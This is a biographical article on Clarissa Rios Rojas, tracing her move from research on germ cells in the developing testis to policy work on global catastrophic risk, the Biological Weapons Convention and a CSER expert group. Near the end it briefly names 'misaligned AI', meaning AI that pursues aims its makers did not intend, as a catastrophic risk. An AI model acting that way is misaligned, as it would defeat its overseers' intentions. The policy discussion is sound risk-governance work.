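# Clarissa Rios Rojas: from molecular biology to policy on existential risk and biological weapons

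## Training in biology and the move into policy, up to early 2020

Clarissa Rios Rojas is a Peruvian molecular biologist who now works as a Political Affairs Officer at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. According to the Global Young Academy's profile *Clarissa Rios Rojas*, her main concern there is biological risk and how it combines with other emerging technologies. She moved from laboratory research to that job through a mentoring charity for Latin American students and policy posts in Peru, at the European Commission, in Geneva and in Cambridge. Most public information about her career comes from biographies that she or her hosts wrote. Their dates mostly agree, but their claims about impact need more caution.

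Global catastrophic risk and existential risk are central terms in her later work. A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would cause failure in systems humanity depends on, such as food supply or health care; one common threshold is the death of more than 10% of people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse that permanently ends humanity's chance of a flourishing future. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity could never recover.

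In science diplomacy, governments use scientific knowledge and contacts in their relations with other states, and they use diplomacy to support science, for instance by negotiating the terms of a shared laboratory. A science-policy interface is a standing arrangement that brings researchers and policymakers together to share knowledge and work out policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is probably the best-known example. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and has been in force since 1975.

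### Degrees and laboratory work

Rios Rojas, born in 1984, took her first degree in biology, with genetics and biotechnology, at the Universidad Nacional Mayor de San Marcos in Lima. She then took a master's in biomedicine and neuroscience at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden and a doctorate in molecular biology at the University of Queensland in Australia. The Organization for Women in Science for the Developing World (OWSD) dates the three degrees to 2008, 2010 and 2017. The names of the universities come from *Meet the Researcher* (2020), a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge institute she joined in March 2020.

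Rios lived in Finland between her time in Lima and Stockholm. She told the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, in *Clarissa Rios Rojas* (2020) that she won a scholarship to go there as an exchange student, studied in Turku for a year and stayed a second year when a laboratory hired her. In *Fitting into the Bigger Picture*, an interview for 500 Women Scientists, she said she first felt like a real scientist at 25, when she published her first article while working at Turku's biotechnology centre. Sweden was harder to afford, and in *Empowering latin american students*, a 2016 appeal for donations, she recalls cleaning ships and houses, babysitting and teaching Spanish to cover her living costs.

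Her early papers cover several diseases. OWSD lists a 2009 paper on endometrial cancer, which reported raised expression of the apolipoprotein E gene in poorly differentiated tumours (those whose cells have lost most resemblance to normal tissue). Another from that year covers genetic studies of glaucoma in Peru. A 2010 paper in *PLOS ONE* measured gene activity in part of the hippocampus of young rats after a chemical had induced prolonged seizures. The cancer and seizure papers both used profiling of which genes are active in a tissue.

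After her master's, she worked in Germany for the pharmaceutical company Evotec, searching for a drug against neurodegenerative disease. According to the Policy Center for the New South, she became interested in the sex chromosomes there and started looking for a leading laboratory in that field. She found one in Brisbane. The think tank dates her doctorate to June 2017, but the Policy Center for the New South's 2016 programme profile, *Rios Rojas*, already describes the PhD as recently finished. Presumably she had completed the research by then and the university conferred the degree later.

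### Germ cells and the developing testis

The laboratory she joined studies how gonads, the organs that become testes or ovaries, form in the embryo. A gonad contains germ cells, which give rise to sperm or eggs, and somatic cells, which make up the rest of the organ. In a male mouse fetus, somatic cells called Sertoli cells gather around the germ cells and enclose them in tubes called testis cords. These later become the seminiferous tubules, where the adult makes sperm. Leydig cells, also somatic, lie between the cords and produce testosterone.

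Biologists had long thought that somatic cells in the developing testis direct the germ cells they surround, and that germ cells do not influence the somatic cells in return. In a review of testis formation, Svingen and Koopman describe the other cell types as depending on signals from Sertoli cells, which themselves develop under the control of two gene-regulating proteins, SRY and SOX9. If this view is right, a fetus should be able to build a normal testis without germ cells.

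Peter Koopman also co-authored the work in which Rios Rojas questioned this. She is first author of two papers on the University of Queensland's publication list for Josephine Bowles's laboratory. In the title of the first, a 2015 review in *Reproduction*, she, Bowles and Koopman asked whether germ cells are "quiet passengers or back-seat drivers". They reviewed studies of gonads that lacked germ cells in a range of animals. Most of the evidence suggested that germ cells are passengers in the mammalian fetus and matter only later, when they help to keep the gonad working and its somatic cells in their proper state. But the data were inconsistent, and mammals differed clearly from other vertebrates and from invertebrates. The three called for closer study with modern cell biology and imaging.

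In a 2016 paper in *Developmental Dynamics*, Rios Rojas, Cassy Spiller, Bowles and Koopman tested the assumption that germ cells have no effect on the rest of the fetal testis. They used mice with two copies of a mutation, written We, that leaves the fetal testis without germ cells, and compared the organ with a normal one. They imaged the testes in three dimensions as well as two, since a flat slice can show that a cord exists without showing how it runs through the organ.

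The testes without germ cells had misshapen, badly organised cords and fewer Sertoli cells than normal, and their Leydig cells expressed characteristic genes at higher levels. Rios Rojas and her colleagues concluded that germ cells send signals that affect both of these somatic cell types.

This corrects the one-way picture, but only in part. The mutant testes still made cords, so germ cells appear to shape the organ without being required for it to form. The conclusion also leaves open whether the signals act directly or indirectly. They could act indirectly by changing the number of Sertoli cells. *Sertoli cells as a hub in testicular development* (2025) reports that changes in the number of fetal Sertoli cells alter the structure of the cords, so a shortage of these cells might by itself account for some of the misshapen tubes. The argument also holds only if the inherited mutation, which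 is present in every cell, has no separate effect on the somatic cells.

She carried into her later work a command of genetics and enough years in the lab to know how such research is done, though her own research had little to do with biological weapons. In the 500 Women Scientists interview she counted 14 years in the lab, which must include her undergraduate years.

### Ekpa'palek

In December 2015, while finishing her doctorate, she founded Ekpa'palek, a non-profit that gives Latin American students free professional guidance. The name comes from Shiwilu, an Indigenous language of the Peruvian Amazon, and she has translated it as teaching a child to take its first steps. In *Empowering through education in Latin America*, an article for her old university, Rios (2017) explains that she founded it because she came from a low-income family in Peru and knew what it was like to pursue a degree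 without money or a network of people to ask.

She made the wider case in a 2018 column for *Nature*, which GoFundMe's *Unlocking Latin-American professional talent* (2018) reproduces at length. The column cites a World Bank finding that only half of Latin Americans and Caribbeans aged 25 to 29 who had ever enrolled in higher education had finished their degrees. The Bank blamed this partly on a lack of mentoring, tutoring and counselling. She argued that good mentoring schemes existed, but mostly for students already in rich countries and usually only in English.

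On Ekpa'palek's website, students looked through mentors' profiles for someone in the right field or country, or with the right language or skill, and got in touch. Some pairs talked once and others kept talking. By December 2018 there were about 40 mentors, nearly all originally from Latin America, offering help in Spanish and Quechua, and 174 students and young professionals had taken part. They wanted better CVs, openings abroad, advice on choosing a speciality and better English. Some asked which countries were most welcoming to gay people, or how to deal with the trauma of rape, and Rios Rojas concluded that mentoring schemes should prepare for personal questions as well as professional ones.

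Ekpa'palek ran other programmes alongside the mentoring, and these changed over time. In 2016 it also matched students with overseas hosts who offered free lodging during an internship. By 2018 her description no longer mentioned this, but it included a programme for Indigenous communities. A women's programme ran throughout. World Pulse's *A project for women empowerment in Latin America* (2019), which she evidently wrote in 2016, describes talks in secondary schools by five professional women, among them a doctor and an aquaculture engineer, on the theory that girls need to see women in a career before they can enter it themselves. Depending on what a community needed, the team also offered workshops on starting a small business with ornamental plants, or on recognising and reporting violence against women.

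The organisation was small and had very little money. Its 2016 appeal sought $1,500, though it priced the work its website needed at $10,000, and donors gave 63 euros in 2018. Helping 174 people in three years is respectable for a volunteer organisation on that budget. The World Economic Forum's *Clarissa Rios Rojas*, a profile from her Cambridge years, gives a total of more than 400 and includes English and Portuguese among the languages. Both totals are her own counts of people helped and don't measure outcomes. She reported that some mentees had gone on to study or do internships at leading universities in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil, but students who look for a mentor online are likely to be determined already, and nobody seems to have compared them with similar students who had no mentor.

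The charity's remedy also does not closely match the World Bank's problem. The Bank was worried about people dropping out, but a student who asks how to become internationally competitive is probably not about to drop out. Helping such students to leave might even worsen the brain drain. Rios Rojas's answer was that online mentoring lets emigrants send back knowledge and connections even if they do not return.

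### Out of the laboratory

Her charity, Ekpa'palek, influenced Rios Rojas's move into policy more than her research on germ cells did. In a spring 2018 interview with 500 Women Scientists, she said that after years of fundamental research she wanted work with a direct effect on social and economic development. Running the charity had convinced her that development problems also needed new local and international policies, so she looked for places to learn how governments make them.

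Most of the programmes that accepted her did so because of the charity. In November 2015, UN Women's platform Empower Women chose her as one of its champions for women's economic empowerment. As champion, she directed Ekpa'palek's women's project, which included talks, workshops and online campaigns, according to the Women Economic Forum's *Clarissa Rios*. In 2016 she joined the emerging leaders' programme of the Atlantic Dialogues, a conference in Marrakesh, sponsored by the German Marshall Fund of the United States and the think tank that later published her portrait. Her subject there was social and gender inequality, but she told the Policy Center for the New South that Marrakesh was "my first step out of science" and that it encouraged her to go on to conferences about science diplomacy.

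She attended many courses over the next two years. OWSD's record includes a South American workshop on scientific advice to governments, in Argentina, and training on involving citizens in science policy, in Bosnia and Herzegovina. At the World Science Forum in Jordan she attended a programme called "Avoiding the Weaponization of Research", which seems to be her first recorded contact with the subject she now works on. She then became a Raisina young fellow through the Asian Forum on Global Governance in India. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, and the German ZEIT-Stiftung sponsored her place. These courses were her retraining, and she credited them, along with Ekpa'palek, for the job offers that followed.

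### Lima, the European Commission and Geneva

The first offer came from Peru, and by late 2017 she was working at OEFA, the environment ministry's agency that monitors and enforces compliance with environmental rules. The World Science Forum's *Dr Clarissa Jazmin Rios Rojas*, a participant's biography from that year, describes her task as getting citizens, particularly women, involved in the agency's monitoring. OWSD also credits her with the agency's first report on gender equality. This policy job was outside her scientific field and drew far more on what she had learned from Ekpa'palek than on her doctorate.

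In May 2018 she was due to start at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, on a project about the social and ethical side of human genomics. She already had a link with the centre, which had co-sponsored the training in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The project's published result is the technical report *Omics in Society* (Rios Rojas, Ribeiro Pereira and Rosa, 2019), on the social, legal and ethical aspects of the field. ("Omics" research studies whole sets of biological molecules at once, such as all of a person's genes.) Such reports supply evidence to European policymakers but do not commit the Commission to any position.

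In May 2019 she took the theme to a wider audience with *From DIY editing to matchmaking by DNA*, published by the World Economic Forum. She argued that genomics had become cheap enough to be used outside universities. Amateurs were practising do-it-yourself biology, companies were selling gene therapies and personal genetic tests, and other firms were combining genomics with artificial intelligence, cloud computing and blockchain. The article is about business and society rather than security, but the spread of powerful techniques beyond a few supervised institutions also raises the question of who might misuse them.

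The first gene-edited babies were born while she was working on these questions. In the 2020 portrait she named them, "born in China in October 2018", as one of the things that made her see emerging technologies as a threat and look for somewhere that combined science with policy advice. The biophysicist He Jiankui announced the births the following month, according to League's *Risky Business*, a post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He Jiankui had made genetic changes that the children could pass on to their descendants, and other scientists objected that he had neglected basic technical and ethical precautions.

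The episode probably turned Rios Rojas's interest in genomics and society into an interest in danger. It cannot be why she left the laboratory, because by October 2018 she had been gone for at least a year and was already studying the ethics of human genomics for the Commission. In *clarissa rios rojas*, a later statement for Cambridge, she described her motive in general terms, saying that science and technology can shape the future, but only if people understand and responsibly manage their risks as well as their benefits.

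Her third policy post, before Cambridge, was at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats, officials and military officers. The World Science Forum's *Dr Clarissa Jazmin Rios Rojas*, a speaker's biography from 2019, lists the GCSP among her past employers or hosts, and CSER places it after the Joint Research Centre. Her biographies give no job title, dates or publications for the post, and CSER describes all three of her posts in one phrase, as evidence and advice on emerging technologies, gender equality and international security. OWSD records two courses at the GCSP, one on the law of weapons and their legal review and the other on geopolitical analysis. It also places her at a Geneva workshop, organised by the BWC's UN staff, on Article X of the treaty, which covers cooperation in the peaceful uses of biology.

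By 2018 Rios Rojas had joined the Global Young Academy, an international body for early-career researchers, and by the following year she was co-leading its working group on science advice. That role recognised her policy work, but her most prominent selection of 2019, an Eisenhower Fellowship, was still tied to her charity. *Twenty-three Latin American and Caribbean Leaders Selected as 2019 Eisenhower Fellows* (2019) lists her as the founder and director of Ekpa'palek, alongside a Colombian senator and a children's author. The fellowship began with a seminar in Philadelphia in October, after which each fellow was to visit eight to ten American cities to meet experts in their field. Fellows were then expected to carry out a concrete project at home. She was at Cambridge within about four months of the closing seminar in November.

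## Research and publications at Cambridge from 2020

Rios Rojas joined CSER as a research associate in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 lockdowns. The centre's philosophers, astronomers, lawyers and economists study disasters such as nuclear war, asteroid impacts and engineered pandemics. She told Cessou (2020), in *ADEL Portrait*, that her task was to "be the bridge between research and policy makers".

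In October 2020 CSER listed her project as Public Policy for Global Risk. Later profiles list her under A Science of Global Risk, which aimed to develop proposals that governments could carry out within their existing policies. The work looks much the same under both names. She was also a Borysiewicz Fellow in 2021–22, according to her profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

Her biographies do not give the date she left, but it was probably in 2023 or later. Open Book Publishers still described her as a current research associate when it published *The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in August of that year. The publisher knew that her co-editor Catherine Richards had left CSER in 2022, so its information was fairly recent, but its description of Rios Rojas could have been some months old because it is nearly identical to World Science Forum's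 *Dr Clarissa Rios Rojas*, an undated speaker's biography. Her later Global Young Academy profile lists her at the UN.

### The 2020 bioengineering horizon scan

Rios Rojas's first publication after she arrived at Cambridge was *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), published in *eLife* in May 2020. It reports a horizon scan carried out the year before with 38 participants. A horizon scan is a structured exercise in which experts propose, score and discuss emerging developments to pick those that deserve early attention. She is one of 36 authors, and her affiliation in the paper is Ekpa'palek, in Lima.

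She also sat on the small panel that recruited the participants, which gave her more influence over the exercise than most other authors had. Catherine Rhodes of CSER, who later wrote a report with her, was on the panel too. That may be how people at the centre came to know her.

Each participant submitted two to five issues, which had to be "novel, plausible and high-impact" and fairly specific, such as a coming change in the rules for modified crops rather than genetic modification in general. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83 issues. Participants then scored every issue from 0 to 1,000, anonymously and without giving any two the same score. Some people spread their scores widely and others bunch them together, so the organisers converted each score to a z-score by subtracting that participant's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that participant's scores. For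 example, an 800 from somebody who averages 500 with a standard deviation of 150 becomes 2. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the top 41.

Twenty-five participants met in Cambridge on 9 October 2019 to discuss this shortlist. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue beforehand, and whoever had proposed it could not speak until three others had. After about ten minutes on an issue, everyone scored it again in private, and the 20 highest-scoring issues made the final list. Rios Rojas probably did not attend. Kemp and colleagues note that the workshop lost its participants from Peru, and her Eisenhower Fellowship began in Philadelphia the same month.

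Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, as had four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but a third of the original scorers were missing, so some of the movement may reflect who took part. A change of mind also doesn't by itself make a forecast more accurate. They cite a review of one long-running exercise in health, which got 14 of 18 developments right, but admit that evaluations of the method are hard to compare. Most participants came from rich countries, and few came from industry or government. The final issues were novel only in a loose sense, since on average 69% of participants had already heard of each one.

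The list has five issues for the next five years, nine for five to ten years and six for later. Several are relevant to weapons. Automated "cloud labs" run experiments for remote customers and may never ask what the experiments are for. Better protein design could yield more lethal or more selective agents. Governments might be tempted to use drugs that act on the brain for policing or counter-insurgency, which Kemp and colleagues feared would in time undermine the Chemical Weapons Convention. Much of the rest concerns farming and medicine, including edible vaccines and pig organs for transplant. The list put pig organs at least ten years away, but surgeons in Maryland gave a patient a gene-edited pig's heart in January 2022. He lived for two months, so the estimate may still prove right for routine use.

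Kemp and colleagues do not say who proposed which issue, but Rios Rojas very likely proposed the entry on human genomics and computing. It covers the same blockchain schemes, cloud storage and machine learning for drug discovery as her 2019 article for the World Economic Forum, in places in almost the same words.

### Opinion articles

In December 2020 she and Luke Kemp, the scan's lead author, presented its results to a general audience. *3 scenarios for how bioengineering could change our world in 10 years* (Kemp and Rios Rojas, 2020) argues that the issues would overlap, and sketches three futures in which several interact. In the first, within five years, cloud labs build drought-tolerant plants whose ecological effects nobody has fully studied. Billionaires fund protein engineering, and the body that polices the chemical weapons ban starts listing some of the new proteins as potential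 weapons. In the second, within ten years, patients benefit from cell therapies and edible vaccines, but hackers steal genomic data that governments had forced citizens to hand over, and some companies use it when hiring.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The experts in the scan scored only the individual issues, not combinations of them. Kemp and Rios Rojas wanted readers to start thinking about regulation and inequality before the technologies matured, so they had the findings made into a comic.

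This appeal to the public continued her 2019 article, in which she complained that companies selling genetic tests faced no international guidelines or quality checks, that nobody was sure who owned the data, and that home experimenters had no consistent ethical guidance. She wanted citizens to help make policy on these issues, and thought scientists first had to explain to them what was at stake. Neither article covers what a government should do when the public and the experts disagree, although Kemp and Rios Rojas describe such a case in the third scenario of 2020, where fake news and political unrest turn people against plants that store more carbon, and the plants never get approval.

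### A guide to policy engagement

Apart from her work with the expert group she led from 2021, her most substantial publication from these years is a handbook, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*. She wrote it with Richards and Rhodes to teach researchers how to get their work used outside universities. An updated version by Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024), published as the anthology chapter *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, dates the original to July 2021. That date is too late, because Rios Rojas cited the report by name at the UN on 5 May, and CSER's *Launch of Pathways to Linking Science and Policy* (2021) records an online launch on 7 June.

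At the launch she said that one aim was to "debunk myths about policy work", according to Kliampa's account of the event, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (2021). The handbook opens with seven such myths. Researchers tend to assume that policy work involves only policymakers, but it also includes businesses and civil society. They also tend to leave it until after publication, whereas Rios Rojas and colleagues want them to involve outsiders while they are still choosing the research question. Three other myths are that governments want advice only from scientists and engineers, that only a change in the law counts as success, and that British universities get no credit for policy work. In fact, the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, rewards effects beyond academia. The remaining two myths are that a researcher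 must first understand the policy cycle and must first take courses, though Rios Rojas had spent about two years on courses herself.

The advice draws on a survey of nine CSER experts, long interviews with six, and a two-hour focus group of 26. She and her co-authors also spoke for half an hour each to a policymaker and a science-policy broker, who connects researchers with officials. Both were also CSER affiliates. The same person could have taken part in the survey, an interview and the focus group, so adding up the figures could overstate the number of people involved. The survey went to staff who already had experience of policy work, and she and her co-authors themselves describe all six case studies as successes.

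A sample like this can show how one well-connected British centre does policy work and what its staff think helps, but not which steps lead to success, because failed attempts may have followed the same steps.

Four of the six cases concern British politics. CSER researchers answered a House of Lords call for evidence on artificial intelligence, advised the Cabinet Office, helped students set up a parliamentary group for future generations, and worked on a bill on the same subject. Another case is the design of a foresight system for the World Health Organization. In the 2024 chapter, Rios Rojas and colleagues add that the bill passed the Lords but ran out of time in the Commons. They still consider it useful because it got Parliament discussing the long term. Some of the advice is very specific, such as following a script instead of improvising when presenting to the Cabinet Office.

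In the sixth case, on the BWC, the researchers began by picking a weakness in the treaty's negotiations and defining the relevant topics. They asked an expert on the process what was realistically achievable, then talked to the people involved to learn what each expected and to build trust. The workshop came only after these conversations. Each participant spoke for five minutes under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear without revealing who said it. The researchers wrote up the discussion in several versions for different readers, sent the report to the treaty's UN staff for circulation, and reused the material in academic and media articles. According to the handbook's checklist, an expert on bioweapons should offer advice around July because states meet every December.

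The workshop report concerned the treaty's Eighth Review Conference in 2016, so the credit belongs to her colleagues and not to her. Getting a report to delegates is a reasonable aim for a small academic centre, but it falls some way short of changing what they do, and neither version of the handbook mentions any decision that states took as a result.

The paper acknowledges that policy work takes time away from research and that officials sometimes never use the advice. Even when policy changes, researchers often can't trace their part in it or claim credit. Application forms for jobs and fellowships usually have a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for policy work.

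CSER evidently had the tracing problem itself. Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend adding a "latest status/final outcome" column to the spreadsheet in which the centre logged its policy work, which suggests that nobody had systematically recorded how these efforts ended. Their checklist also includes the question of what would have happened without the researchers' involvement. This is the right question, but they do not answer it for any of their six cases.

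Rios Rojas and colleagues are also unsure where advice ends and lobbying begins. Their checklist includes questions a campaigner would ask, such as whether a researcher's story has emotional appeal and whether politicians have heard why a recommendation will not lose them votes. They suggest that CSER staff meet to work out the difference between "science advocacy" and "lobbying". This is a fair suggestion, but the handbook could have started to explain the difference itself.

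Kliampa reports that Ernesto Fernández Polcuch, of UNESCO's office in Peru, raised a different difficulty at the launch. He said that Latin America's presidential systems differ from Western Europe's parliamentary ones, and that research has to take account of its setting. That difference seriously limits a guide with so many British examples. The foreign governments on CSER's list of partners were all in Europe or North America, apart from Israel and Singapore. CSER's *New Report* mentions that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, paid for a Spanish translation, which made the guide easier to read in Lima but did not change its examples.

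### The statement to the UN in May 2021

On 5 May 2021 Rios Rojas made a short statement to the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation as a CSER researcher and a member of the Global Young Academy. She began with biodiversity. Economists and ecologists had already assessed the worldwide costs of losing it, including in the Dasgupta Review. She asked governments to set up formal global mechanisms to monitor how emerging technologies affect biodiversity, including any unintended catastrophes.

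She then urged every country to create an office to understand and manage future risks from technology. This was her most practical proposal, since a government can act on it alone, and Finland and Singapore already had roughly similar bodies. A global monitoring system would require states to agree on who monitors and who pays, which she did not discuss.

Her third point was that injustice and inequality drive extreme risk by worsening hazards such as climate change and conflict, and by leaving societies more vulnerable and less able to respond. She therefore wanted social scientists to help assess technological threats. Finally, she described scientists as governments' allies, ready to "co-create" policy with them. She offered the Pathways report as an example, though it is a rather one-sided one because its authors interviewed only one policymaker.

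### *The Era of Global Risk*

Inequality is also a major theme of *The Era of Global Risk*, the collection that marked CSER's tenth anniversary in 2023. Rios Rojas edited it with the philosopher SJ Beard, the astronomer Martin Rees and Catherine Richards. All four signed the introduction, but she wrote none of the ten chapters. The editors call the book the first interdisciplinary survey of the field since 2008, which is fair if one leaves out single-author books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

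In the introduction, Beard and colleagues argue that the dangers to humanity come increasingly from "poor governance, short-termism, and a too narrow focus on economic productivity" and less from outside threats. They base this trend on World Economic Forum surveys, in which the leading worries in 2006 were terrorism and pandemic influenza, while environmental risks dominated the ten-year outlook by 2022. The surveys measure what leaders fear, but the editors say they care more about what leaders ought to fear.

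In one chapter, Lalitha Sundaram writes that scientists' own culture and self-governance can make research safer, alongside top-down regulation. Natalie Jones argues that the field has focused on reckless or malicious actors and neglected the systems of extraction and oppression behind them, and Luke Kemp calls climate change a "tragedy of the elite". Kelsey Lane Warmbrod, Kobi Leins and Nancy Connell contrast the speed of modern biology with a system of control that often still relies on the BWC. Their chapter is the closest to Rios Rojas's later work.

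The contributors disagree on some points, including what counts as a global catastrophe. The chapter on military AI sets the threshold at a million deaths, far below the common one of 10% of the world's population, and some researchers whom the editors cite use 25%. The editors also warn that the field is splitting between people who work on environmental risks and people who work on technology. Someone who works on technology might object that justice is the wrong place to start, because engineered pathogens or advanced AI could kill everyone whether or not their government was fair. Jones answers that policies can reduce risk and injustice together, and her main example is climate policy, though this is harder to argue for a laboratory accident.

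The book's diagnosis is also hard to reconcile with the advice in Pathways. In the 2024 chapter, Rios Rojas and colleagues tell researchers to fit their message to policymakers' existing aims, and describe changing how policymakers frame an issue as "a very tall order". But if short-termism and the pursuit of growth are sources of danger, proposals that accommodate them will leave much of that danger in place. The bill on future generations was an attempt to change the framing, and it never became law.

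## The expert group on governing global catastrophic risks, 2021–2023

The Pathways handbook was a guide for researchers on approaching governments. From 2021, Rios Rojas also set up an expert group at CSER as a science-policy interface for catastrophic risk. In *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance*, Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues (2023) describe how the group formed and what they think it achieved. Rios Rojas is the first of 11 authors, all of whom took part in the group's work at some stage.

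The group's funding came from the CSER project she already worked on. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* lists the whole grant at $1,606,435. The grant also paid for forecasting research and policy design, but one of the project's three strands was building a wider community of people who manage global risks.

### Why officials rarely use the research

States mostly govern catastrophic risks one at a time. The BWC covers biological weapons, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons covers nuclear ones, and neither does much to address how such dangers might interact. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp found clusters of rules on warfare, climate change and pandemics, though their effectiveness was often doubtful. For asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and catastrophic uses of AI, they found mostly gaps in policy.

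Research could help fill the gaps, but Rios Rojas and colleagues give three reasons why work on catastrophic risk has particular trouble reaching officials. The field is young, so researchers can't claim very firm conclusions and have to argue from the size of the danger instead. Officials haven't asked for the research because the subject isn't on their agendas, so someone has to persuade them that it matters before offering advice. And governments already struggle with ordinary risks, which compete for the same attention.

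The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation that helped run the group's first workshop, encountered this last problem in its own dealings with officials. They wondered why they should focus on unlikely events when so much of what was already happening seemed dangerous.

The youth of the field is probably the most difficult of these obstacles, since a workshop can introduce researchers to officials but cannot strengthen the limited evidence. Officials were already becoming more interested, at least at the UN. In September 2021 the Secretary-General published *Our Common Agenda*, a programme of reforms that called for better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks and for a UN report on global risk every five years.

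### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Rios Rojas and colleagues use a standard formula from disaster research:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the dangerous event, exposure is who or what it could harm, and vulnerability is how badly they would suffer. Suppose a port has a 10% chance of closing in any year, two million people depend on grain shipped through it, and a fifth of them would go hungry if it closed. The expected number of people going hungry is 0.1 × 2,000,000 × 0.2, or 40,000 a year. Grain stores that cut the share to a twentieth would reduce the expected number to 10,000 a year, even though the port would be just as likely to close.

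Under this formula, governments can therefore do something about hazards they cannot prevent. Rios Rojas and colleagues trace vulnerability to factors including poverty, inequality, misinformation, political polarisation and distrust of government, which makes many ordinary social policies relevant to catastrophic risk.

Their main example is food. Farmers once sold what they grew directly to consumers at a market. Food now depends on long chains of industrial inputs and products, which can fail at many more points, including trade agreements, shipping, refrigerated storage and speculation on futures. The report does not follow a particular failure through the system, but if ships stopped carrying fertiliser, for example, the next harvest would shrink and traders would bid up the price of what remained. Governments of grain-importing countries would then face higher bread prices and perhaps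 riots, which would leave them less able to handle the next shock.

The comparison is a little unfair to modern trade. A village that lives off its own market goes hungry when the local crop fails, whereas a country with ships and cold stores can buy food elsewhere. Long supply chains seem to have replaced frequent local shortages with rarer ones that could spread much further, and people who worry about global catastrophe have reason to dislike that change even if it has saved many lives.

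The formula also handles cascades poorly because it treats its three terms as separate. In the fertiliser case, the first failure raises vulnerability to the second, which may itself be a new hazard. Rios Rojas and colleagues accept that a society's response can amplify or absorb the damage, but the formula has no term for this. No one has a reliable probability to enter for most existential risks either. The formula is more useful for sorting possible measures than for calculating how likely humanity is to survive.

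The report lists the misuse or unintended consequences of poorly regulated AI as a danger alongside biological weapons, nuclear war, extreme climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The group sought members with expertise in AI and held a workshop session on auditing AI systems, but most of its programme concerned risk in general.

### Recruiting the members

CSER's *Clarissa Rios Rojas selected to advise UN and WEF* (2020) announced two appointments that September, one of them to an expert group reviewing a new research agenda on disaster risk for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations. The resulting framework, published in 2021, covers how to define, assess and manage existential risks and what sort of governance might suit them. CSER reported that its work featured prominently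 in the framework, but this doesn't show which parts, if any, Rios Rojas influenced.

She was also a fellow of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Frontier Risks, which advised the Forum on how disruptions spread and which ones it might be overlooking. Her World Science Forum biography also lists white papers for World Economic Forum councils, foresight reports for the G20 and the World Health Organization, and expert advice to the OECD on global catastrophic risk. The same biography describes her as an adviser to the British parliament on the future generations bill and to the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism. "Expert adviser" can mean one consultation or years of work, and her biographies do not say what she advised.

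Between February and April 2021, CSER asked 20 people what needed to change in the governance of catastrophic risks, what a workshop could achieve and whom to invite. They included someone from the Finnish government and two members of the House of Lords. But the consultation was to a fair extent internal, since six of the 20 are listed under CSER's name and one of the two peers, Martin Rees, directed the grant.

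The team then invited academics who already knew something about policy, and "policy brokers" with an interest in future risks. It worked from a list of the expertise it wanted, which ranged from biological and nuclear risk to disaster preparedness, diplomacy and development finance. The group formed in July 2021. Of the 31 members whom Rios Rojas and colleagues list, 18 came from policy and 13 from academia. Two worked at the GCSP, her former host in Geneva, and one of them, Jean-Marc Rickli, became a co-author of the report.

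| Region given for members | Number |
|---|---|
| Europe | 11 |
| North America | 5 |
| South America | 5 |
| Asia | 4 |
| Oceania | 3 |
| Africa | 1 |
| Central America and the Caribbean | 1 |
| Middle East | 1 |

For some members, the region is evidently where they came from rather than where they worked. Rios Rojas is counted as South American and her CSER colleague Shahar Avin as Middle Eastern, though both worked in Cambridge. The report also mentions colleagues from more than 30 organisations, but the members' list has only 23, plus one independent member. The two figures are consistent if the higher one includes the organisations of people who joined only the first consultation or came later as guests.

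### Workshops and monthly meetings

Rios Rojas asked the Simon Institute to help design the first workshop, held online over two days in October 2021. According to the institute, about 30 people attended, half of them researchers on existential risk and half officials who managed risk in international organisations.

The group's members agreed that their mission was to build a network that would support the global governance of these risks through scientific evidence and diplomacy. They then ranked what most needed to change. For researchers, the priorities included an agenda built around questions that policymakers need answered, training in how to write for policymakers, and guides to treaties such as the BWC. For policy, members wanted training for officials, a list of policy ideas, and a map of who governs what, with their constraints and important dates. Most of this would help people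 work on policy but did not yet amount to a position on what the policy should be.

The group then met monthly from January to May 2022. Members discussed guides for scientists, examples of science-policy interfaces elsewhere, a database of policy recommendations, a proposed scientific advisory body for the BWC, and the UN's plans under *Our Common Agenda*. No more than 18 of the 31 members attended any meeting. The most popular meeting, on the UN's planned Summit of the Future, began at 2 p.m. British time, and the least popular, on good practice in policy, began at 9 a.m. Members who missed meetings blamed their workload, other commitments or the time zone. Members kept in touch better by email than through the LinkedIn group or the shared Google folders, which only some of them used often.

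Rios Rojas also looked for new members. On 25 May 2022, she spoke at the UN's Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction in Bali. Her 15-minute slot was part of the informal programme, according to UNDRR's *Ignite Stage Agenda*. UNDRR's *Building a science-policy interface to tackle the global governance* describes her talk as "a direct invitation" to join the group. Her examples of catastrophic risk included nuclear winter and "misaligned AI", meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The report does not name anyone who joined because of the talk.

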